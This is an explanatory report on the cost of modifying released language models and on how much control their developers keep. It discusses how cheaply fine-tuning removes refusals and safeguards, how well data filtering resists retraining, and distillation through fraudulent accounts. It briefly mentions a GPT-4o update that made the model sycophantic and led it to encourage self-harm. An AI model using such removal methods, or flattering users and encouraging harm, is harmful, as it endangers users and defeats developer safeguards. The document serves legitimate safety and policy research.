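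The tools for RL are also less mature than those for SFT. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, says that open RL software lags behind what frontier labs use, and that other small labs compensate by buying private datasets and hiring large engineering teams. His own lab, the nonprofit Open Athena, built its tools and data in the open. He estimates that its 67-billion-parameter model, Snowball, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size.

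Agents can't yet supply the most advanced skills in the field. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", whose work covers much more than fine-tuning. Lambert (2026) warns in a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible, as pretraining was at the start of 2023. He attributes this to the resources required and thinks a lot of funding and commitment could solve the problem.

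## Which properties are cheap to change and which are costly

Changing the style of a released model's responses costs a few dollars in computing. Training it in a field or a language, or increasing the amount of text it can handle, costs hundreds to many thousands of dollars. The table orders eleven properties by the approximate price of a modest but useful change, counting only the training run at $2.74 per H100-hour. The last row gives the price of training a model from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this for models with 6.9 billion parameters, using about 20,000 H100-hours each.

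| Property | Example | Training data | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and format | LIMA's examples on an 8B model | 1,000 answers | 0.4 | $1 |
| Expressed values | Rozado's political texts on an 8B model | 6.8 million tokens | 0.45 | $1.25 |
| Persona | Open Character Training, 8B | 6 million tokens of paired answers, then 12,000 texts | 0.7 | $2 |
| One narrow task | Airbnb's classifier, 2B | 300,000 examples (assumed) | under 2 | $5 |
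| Competition math | s1, 32B | 1,000 solutions | 7 | $19 |
| Agentic skill | Calling functions, 1.7B to 4B | chosen by an AI agent | up to 10 | up to $30 |
| Field knowledge | Cisco's security model, 8B | 5.1 billion tokens | 170 | $470 |
| A new language | 8B model | 10 to 100 billion tokens (assumed) | 340 to 3,400 | $900 to $9,200 |
| Vocabulary | All tokens replaced, 8B model | probably as much as a new language | – | – |
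| Context length | SmolLM3, 3B | 100 billion tokens | 1,300 | $3,500 |
| Architecture | A new 6.9B model | 550 billion tokens | 20,000 | $55,000 |

The first four prices are too close to rank, and preparing the examples usually costs far more than any of these runs. Several changes in the table also have much more expensive versions. OpenThinker3-7B's math training cost about $22,000, Thomson's training on long research tasks about $175,000, and Composer 2 an estimated $26 million or more. The table's order holds for a first improvement, but someone who wants a top score in coding can easily spend more than someone who adds a language.

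### Languages, vocabulary, context length and architecture

A model's ability in a language is cheap to improve if pretraining covered that language. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU with a program of about 500 bytes, which is far too small to contain much French. If pretraining included little of the language, the modifier has to continue pretraining on text in that language. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each billion tokens of training takes about 34 H100-hours and costs $92. The table assumes 10 to 100 billion tokens. The lower end is twice what Cisco used to teach one field to a model that could already handle English.

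A model may also never learn a language as well if that language is introduced late in training. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, math, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. These models consistently ended with a higher loss on English than models that had started with English. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the models that started with English were also trained on about twice as much of it. However, Harwani and Zheng say that each half was long enough for learning to level off.

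Harwani and Zheng found a possible cause in small image-recognition networks. Narrow networks reused many of the same units for the old and new tasks and did worse on the new one. Wide networks reused fewer, and the order of training hardly mattered. This suggests that a large released model would have less trouble learning a language added late. The language experiments can't confirm this, because the larger models also got more data and so had about the same share of their capacity in use as the small ones.

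Mixing English into 30% of the training steps from the beginning reduced the gap, but only the original developer can do that. Someone who downloads the finished weights can't change the order in which the developer trained the model on different languages. The most recent language also matters, at least in tiny models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models with 5 to 27 million parameters on one language after another, and they learned Vietnamese best when English came just before it.

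A model costs more to run in a language its vocabulary doesn't suit. If the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, needs twice as many tokens for a sentence in Burmese, answers in Burmese cost about twice as much and only half as much text fits in the prompt. Replacing the vocabulary fixes this but discards trained weights, because the model stores a row of numbers for every token it can read and usually another for every token it can write. With 128,000 tokens and two rows of 4,096 numbers per token, that is about a billion parameters, or an eighth of an 8-billion-parameter model.

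The new rows have to be learned from text, and those for rare tokens take longest. If a token appears once in every 50 million and its row needs 100 occurrences to train, that takes 5 billion tokens of text, or about $460 of computing for an 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing every token at once probably takes much more, because the remaining layers were trained with the old rows.

Context length is the number of tokens a model can handle at once. A model trained on passages of 2,048 tokens hasn't been trained to relate words that are further apart, so extending its context requires training on longer documents. Tice and colleagues extended the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens during a training stage of 50 billion tokens. That stage's share of the total computing was about 1,800 H100-hours, or $5,000. Only half the tokens came from long documents, so extending the context alone might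 cost less. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the 100-billion-token stage on long documents comes to about $37,000.

Long passages also cost more per token, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. The 6PD formula leaves this out. As a share of the computing that the formula does count, the comparisons add roughly

(layers × width × context length) / parameters

where width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. For 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 6.9 billion parameters, the extra is 4% at 2,048 tokens, 31% at 16,384 and about 250% at 131,072.

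Changing the architecture, such as the number of layers or how they connect, takes the most resources, because trained weights only fit the architecture they were trained in. At worst, the modifier has to pretrain the model again. Pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter Tice baseline cost $55,000, but the model scored only 53% on MMLU and 35% on GSM8K after post-training. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took more than 130 times as many GPU-hours.

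### How much a model has to store and protect

The properties that are easy to change are mostly ones the model already learned in pretraining, such as sarcasm, political argument and helpful advice. For properties that are hard to change, training has to add information, and the amount varies enormously.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 to 32 billion bits. The short program that took Olmo 3 32B to 72% on grade-school math had 4,358 bits. Cisco's 5.1 billion tokens of security text, at about 3 bits per token, contain about 15 billion bits, or roughly half or more of the model's capacity. This is an upper limit on what the model would learn from the text, since much of the text repeats what the model knows or is too random to be worth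 storing. But even a thousandth of that amount would be thousands of times the size of the math program.

A model with little spare capacity can take in new information only by overwriting some of what it has learned. Marek and colleagues showed this with two 6-million-parameter models trained mostly on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for getting worse at what they already knew. The model trained on less data improved at Spanish without losing English, but the other could improve only by getting worse at English.

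Released models vary widely in the number of training tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 32B was trained on about 170 in its main pretraining stage, Llama-3-8B on nearly 1,900, and the smallest models on the market on up to 60,000. Someone who wants to add a language or a field is therefore probably better off starting from a larger model, even though each token takes more compute to train on.

Existing abilities also need protection when there is plenty of room. With replay, the usual remedy, training reduces a combined loss:

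L = L_new + λ × L_replay

L_new is the loss on the new examples, L_replay measures how much the model has changed on old text, and λ sets the weight of L_replay. People who modify a model rarely have its original pretraining text, so Marek and colleagues had the model write a substitute. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced the beginnings of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

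The method was tested on a model learning Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on science and general knowledge. Penalizing changes in its predictions on text it had written itself prevented almost all of that loss. Simply training on another developer's pretraining data made forgetting worse, apparently because the model then had two new things to learn. In a separate test on a 205-million-parameter model, a LoRA adapter learned less math than full fine-tuning and forgot more, so adapters don't reliably prevent forgetting.

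Pairing every batch of new examples with an equal batch of replay takes two to three times as much computing, including what it takes to get the original model's predictions and generate the replay text. This adds a few dollars when training a persona, but would add hundreds of thousands of dollars when training on 200 billion tokens of legal text.

### Whether models drift back

Even a change that works may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, and call this elasticity. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, and ask what happens when someone adds a little more data. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller fine-tuning data and D₃ the addition. With γ₁ and γ₂ for how poorly the model compresses the first two, they derive

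dγ₂/dl ∝ k × dγ₁/dl, where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

When a model is trained further, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. Olmo 3 had about 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, so the ratio between them, k, is about 120, and further training should damage the effects of post-training about 120 times as fast as those of pretraining. For a modifier's 25 million tokens, k would be 220,000.

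Those numbers shouldn't be taken literally. The theorem leaves out constant factors and assumes the data follow a particular statistical distribution. It also describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas in practice someone modifying a model trains it on them one after another, and the most recent dataset has the most influence.

The experiments are more persuasive than the derivation. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. The more positive or safe examples a model had seen, the faster it lost this behaviour at first. The loss then slowed, as expected if the model was approaching its pretrained state. The loss was also faster in larger Qwen models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion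 tokens.

A second test compared moving a model forward to a later stage of fine-tuning with moving it back to an earlier one. Going back gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss may also be lower because the earlier model's answers are easier to predict.

Later work has partly confirmed the effect. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found quick reversals in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, however long the original fine-tuning had lasted. Models that had learned to misbehave also recovered after a few steps on harmless data. This fits the earlier finding that 10,000 ordinary conversations removed almost all of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

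Huang and colleagues also explain why some changes are less stable than others. In the simplest version of their theory, the force pushing a model back is

R = −S × Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) × Σ bⱼ²

S is the share of answers that show the trained behavior. The aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in those answers, and the bⱼ are the same probabilities for the other answers. Suppose S is 90% and the other answers are spread evenly over ten openings. If the trained answers always open with the same word, R is −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten openings, R is −0.08, about a tenth as strong. In the experiments, models trained on safe answers that followed a fixed template lost their safety faster than those trained on varied answers, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. Someone modifying a model can therefore make a change last longer by varying the wording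 of the examples, which takes almost no extra effort. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that most of the drift comes from the examples in later training that differ most from what the model would have said.

Models that had been trained to show a behavior and then trained out of it relearned it faster than they had first learned it. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster they relearned. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this, because the models had returned to about their original scores.

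Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found no drift back when they gave their 6.9-billion-parameter models harmless further training. They had added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data, then measured how often a model chose the worse of two actions. That rate did rise during standard post-training. It rose from 9% to 13% when the documents were spread through all of pretraining, and from 6% to 24% when a tenth as many were used, all in the last stage of pretraining. The drift was smaller with more documents, as Ji and colleagues would predict, but the post-training data concerned other kinds of risk and could have caused the shift by itself.

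### Long pretraining and fragile models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that heavily pretrained models are easier to damage, even if more pretraining also makes models spring back harder. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but the fine-tuned versions got worse once pretraining passed about 2.5 trillion. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on reasoning and general questions. This put it level with a model pretrained on half as much text.

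The effect didn't appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the effect appeared in the smaller model at 2,500. If the threshold depends on this ratio, which nobody has shown, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens, not far above the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama-3-8B.

Two groups have since traced the fragility to how pretraining ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end, which improves the base model but leaves its weights in a spot where small shifts do more harm. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the harm as

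increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

‖Δ‖ is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and κ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Doubling ‖Δ‖ quadruples the damage, and doubling κ doubles it.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) followed SmolLM3 through pretraining and found that forgetting jumped just when Hugging Face began to lower the learning rate. They conclude that this decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, makes models fragile. Decay may not be the full explanation, because in Springer's controlled experiments on models with 15 to 90 million parameters, the learning rate decayed to zero for every model, and those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. But the models trained on more tokens had also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the two causes are hard to separate.

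Fine-tuning at a low learning rate can limit the damage to a model's general ability. Rofin and colleagues compared runs that had reached the same training loss on four 1-billion-parameter models, and the models trained at lower rates had kept more of that ability. But Marek and colleagues found that halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps, so this protection takes more compute. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that moving gradually from pretraining text to instructions, or mixing in some pretraining text throughout, also reduced the damage in OLMo-1B.

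The original developer has better options. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained it on the last 50 billion with a method that keeps the loss low even when the weights shift slightly. The model then forgot 31% less when fine-tuned on math. The method doubles the compute, so by the 6PD formula that stage would cost about $1,150. An outsider could pay for it, but would need the checkpoint from before the final stage. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models pretrained with stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, did better after fine-tuning on reasoning, and that the best base model wasn't always the best after fine-tuning. It therefore makes sense to fine-tune two or three candidates briefly before choosing a base from public rankings.

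### Exceptions to the order

Some cheap changes damage other properties of the model. The $1,050 realignment of Qwen3.5-397B made it more politically neutral but easier to mislead about overruled precedents. Chen and colleagues also report that factuality fell from 76.2 to 71.7 and multilingual ability from 77.6 to 74.2. The later stages raised multilingual ability to 78.4, but factuality only to 73.7.

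The same stage also raised the score on long documents from 53.0 to 74.6, though nobody had aimed for this, and all the later training added less than a point. Four hours of preference training on political and general questions can't have taught the model to read long texts. It probably removed some fault in how the original model answered, since the smaller Qwen3.6-35B already scored 73.8 and realignment didn't change that. Getting a model to use the context it already has can therefore take very little training, although extending the number of tokens it accepts takes a lot.

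Changes that take a lot of data, compute or skill take much less once a developer includes them in the next base model. For example, LIMO's 817 solutions worked far better on Qwen2.5 than on Qwen1.5, because Alibaba had already put better math and code into the newer model's pretraining. The same may be happening with work as an agent, since training on 324 recorded sessions more than doubled Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score at post-training other models. Waiting for a better base model works for math and coding, which every large developer wants to improve, but it is much less likely to help someone who needs a model to know a language with few speakers or one company's internal rules.

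## What remains of the developer's control after release

Anyone who modifies a released model starts from what its developer chose to teach it in pretraining. Researchers disagree about how much control this gives the developer after release. Some think it gives none, because a small amount of training gave the model its tone, values and refusals, so a small amount can replace them. Others think developers keep real influence through what they leave out of pretraining, what they withhold from the release, and how much data, compute and skill an outsider needs to restore what is missing.

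### Measuring control by the modifier's costs

A developer can't forbid changes to a downloaded model but might be able to make some of them expensive. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, therefore proposed measuring control by the modifier's costs. They compare the released weights, θ, with random weights in a model of the same design, θ₀, and calculate what the released weights save:

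data advantage = S(θ, n) − S(θ₀, n)

compute advantage = C(θ₀, p) − C(θ, p)

S is the best score a modifier can reach with n examples, and C is the compute needed to reach score p. If starting from the released model has no advantage over starting from scratch in either S or C for some harmful use, the developer has as much control over that use as if it had never published the model. By this standard, developers have almost no control over a model's persona, since changing it takes less than one H100-hour and pretraining takes about 20,000.

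Henderson and colleagues also tried to build a model that resists one particular use. They wanted a very small language model to stay good at guessing people's professions from short biographies, with the pronouns replaced by "they", but be useless for guessing their gender. During training, they repeatedly simulated someone fine-tuning the model to guess gender, then adjusted the starting weights so that the fine-tuning would fail. Even with the best of 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings, the model learned to guess gender only about as well as one starting from random weights. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to block up to 1,000 real ones.

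That experiment covered one task on a tiny model, and the developer had to know in advance which task to block. Published studies on larger models have found that undoing safety training takes few resources. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes laborious.

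Even if a change takes a lot of data, compute and skill, only one person needs to make it, because that person can share the modified weights with everyone else.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

If a model never learned something, a few examples can't bring it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the pretraining data is therefore a more durable safeguard than training a finished model. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on areas of biology that someone could misuse. They measured the effect with public test questions on related but fairly harmless science.

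The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 5.0% of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much arithmetic as training, but it occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU-hours. That is about 14% of the GPU-hours needed to pretrain a model of this size.

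The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests, and on one version of the biology questions they scored no better than chance. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. Less than a tenth as much training had defeated safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on unrelated text also quickly eroded those safeguards, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. This is useful to a developer whose customers mean no harm but retrain the model for their own work.

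The protection adds little to the cost of changing a model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a 10,000-step training run takes about 10 GPU-hours and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the amount of training the models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues present it as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. Either way, 10 GPU-hours is about a two-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining, so someone who starts from the released weights still avoids nearly all of that compute.

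O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount", and that anyone able to run a short fine-tuning job could easily run a longer one. They expect data to be the greater obstacle. The researchers who built the public test questions and the accompanying text collection reported spending over $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise. This fits the view that people and data cost more than computing. But nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be, and part of the $200,000 paid for the questions, not the text.

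O'Brien and colleagues also found that when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. A model that can search the web may therefore make up for much of what its developer left out. They point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model, so the model may add little in such cases. A second safeguard, added after pretraining, made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the team tried.

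#### Knowledge and behavior

Filtering pretraining data seems to work for knowledge but not for general behavior. Other teams had removed toxic text from pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that one of the resulting models wasn't consistently harder to corrupt than its unfiltered counterpart. They suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. If so, the two positions on control are mostly about different properties. Those who say release ends control are right about tone, persona and values, which also took the fewest resources to change, but developers keep some influence over specialized knowledge.

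How much control developers keep after release may depend on how finely they filter the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. When they hid only the words and phrases, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. When they dropped whole documents, the equivalent was about a 30th of the compute. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

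The factor of 7,000 describes how ignorant the model is, not how much text is needed to teach it. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as restoring it after unlearning, a kind of post-training meant to remove knowledge. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much. Both multiples are much smaller than the factors for ignorance.

Maiwald and colleagues measured the price of undoing data filtering in models that predict protein sequences instead of words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data hurt larger models more than smaller ones, and the price of recovering the lost ability also rose with size. For their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, recovery still cost under $80 and took less than half a percent of the compute used for pretraining. They suggest that the price could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it rose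 in proportion to size, which they haven't shown, recovery for a model a hundred times as large would cost about $8,000, which many companies could afford. They conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the relevant data.

Weak filtering may achieve nothing. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several other biology collections. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues compared the larger model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology text had not been halved. They found no substantial difference in biology. Halving the data should indeed make little difference if skill rises as slowly with data as the scaling laws suggest.

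### What a modified model adds to those already available

Even an easy modification does limited harm if anyone could get the same abilities from another model. OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker with millions of dollars for computing could do with the model in biology and cybersecurity. On average, the altered model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It was also only slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

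OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and it may have missed better ways to raise the model's abilities. But it didn't try to raise the abilities of rival open models in the same way, so it probably overestimated what gpt-oss added to them. The study dates from August 2025, when the best models were far weaker, so its results don't show whether releasing a 2026 model would be equally safe.

Keeping the weights of a leading model private seems to delay the spread of its abilities by months, not years, before open models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. The gap across all abilities had averaged four months since January. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in its *How Far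 Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two groups use different tests and different models, so comparing their figures doesn't establish whether the gap is still closing.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes that there is little point in debating whether Anthropic should restrict access to a powerful cybersecurity model if free ones will soon do the same work. Attackers may not even need to modify a free model, and a careful developer's safeguards matter less when a comparable model has none. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

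But a six-month gap can matter a great deal to someone who has to fix software flaws before attackers find them. Wallace and colleagues point out another weakness in the argument. Suppose each new open model scores two points higher than the last on some dangerous ability, and serious harm becomes likely at 20 points above today's level. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, yet the tenth release reaches the dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as the increase over existing models.

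Test scores also don't measure how hard misuse is to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Two equally capable models can therefore pose different risks if only one of their developers can see how people use the model.

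Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. No one could have predicted this harm from scores on biology or cybersecurity tests.

### Staged release, hosting and licenses

A developer has the most control before it publishes the weights. In a staged release, it first offers partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and can strengthen the safeguards or change its plans before anyone can download the model. Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show that a developer can't roll back copies people have already downloaded. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The company couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

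Developers can also withhold the base model, the training data or earlier pretraining checkpoints. This hinders people who want to make thorough improvements more than people who want to remove refusals.

Hosted fine-tuning gives a developer more lasting control, but inspecting customers' data can miss harmful changes. Several of the studies on harmful modification that Casper and colleagues cite used developers' own fine-tuning services. For very large open models, some of this control passes to whoever owns the hardware. Few people can run a trillion-parameter model on their own machines, so a company that rents out processors could refuse a job even if the original developer can't.

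Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to give different customers different abilities without training a separate model for each. Next to the main part of each layer, they add a small module for every sensitive field. The layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in)

E₁ is the main part of the model and is always on. The other Eᵢ are modules, and the developer sets mᵢ to 1 to switch module Eᵢ on or to 0 to remove it. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes the rest of the model, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in that module.

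The team first tried this on children's stories sorted by topic. With a topic's module on, the model predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that had received 95% of the training compute. Separate models trained on filtered data reached 96%. For one of the removed topics, the figure dropped to 61%, compared with 65% for filtering. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering. Later experiments covered virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and used models with up to 5 billion parameters.

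With this method, a developer could host the full model for vetted customers and publish only the version without the sensitive modules. In a test with about half a million tokens, removing a module was about as effective as filtering at withstanding later fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with substantially more data or computing power would recover part of what was removed, so a published version would probably have the same weakness as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

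Licenses can restrict what people do with weights they already have. Henderson and colleagues give the example of OpenRAIL, a family of licenses that forbid uses such as defamation, disinformation and medical advice. To enforce one, the developer has to find out who broke it, have the money to sue, and hope that the offender lives in a country whose courts will act. A license probably deters established companies fairly well, because they have assets and a reputation to lose, but it does little to deter anonymous individuals. Vetting people before they download a model can also fail. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants, but someone leaked it.

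### Distillation from closed models

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't keep its abilities exclusive, because others can train their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, among others |
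|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | work as an agent, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It has since built software to detect this kind of activity, tightened checks on new accounts and begun sharing information with other developers. It is also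 working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the three collections would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. At $10 per million tokens, they would cost $320,000. That is little compared with the cost of pretraining, but the collections are large for fine-tuning, since 800,000 examples were enough to turn ordinary Qwen and Llama models into capable reasoning models. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a substantial training set.

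The main objection to Anthropic's accusation is that everyone distills models, and *Fortune* (2026) raises the question of where "industry standard practice begins". Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading developers routinely distill their own models. University researchers have also trained models on answers from other companies' models, including OpenAI's for Alpaca and Google's for s1. Anthropic objects to competitors using false accounts and breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. *Fortune* describes this as a violation of corporate law, but Anthropic's post alleges only a breach of the company's own rules.

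Two of Anthropic's broader claims are harder to assess. It says the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that this strengthens the case for restricting chip exports, a policy it has long supported. Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in both claims, and the number of exchanges can't show how much they improved any model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made large gains in math through reinforcement learning without a teacher model's solutions, so distillation can't explain all the progress.

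Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The weakened refusals of OpenThinker3-7B support this, though a developer who wanted to keep refusals could add safety examples.

A closed developer, too, can only make its model's abilities slower and more expensive to copy. It can close accounts and hide some of the model's reasoning, but customers can still train other models on the useful answers it sells.

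### What users gain from loose control

Because retraining is this cheap, people can also correct values in a model that they never chose. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so users elsewhere can train its models to stop avoiding them, much as Thomson Reuters changed Qwen's political answers for about $1,050 in computing. Someone else can add a slant just as cheaply, and people who use the altered model may not know who changed it or why.

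Independence from the developer matters to organizations that build on a model, because the developer of a hosted model can replace it, raise its price or stop serving a whole country. A hospital that has tested a downloaded model on its own reports can keep that version for years. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also lists easier collaboration and the freedom to adapt a model to users' needs as advantages of open-weight models. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report, rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. It credits open models with enabling research and widening access, but stresses that nobody can contain them after release.

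Safety research also depends heavily on open weights. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the best of its time. O'Brien and colleagues published their models trained on filtered and unfiltered data so that others could study how missing knowledge shows up inside a model, but they withheld the text they had removed. Maiwald and colleagues released neither their weights nor their fine-tuning code because of the risk of misuse, which makes the prices they report harder for other researchers to check.

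Stronger control would make released models less useful to legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, which removed many harmless documents, and in Rathi and Radford's experiments, hiding medical text made the models slightly worse at biology. Henderson and colleagues add that somebody has to decide which uses to block, and that those decisions can be biased. A laboratory that wanted a filtered model to help with vaccines would have to find the missing text and pay for the same retraining as someone planning to misuse the model.
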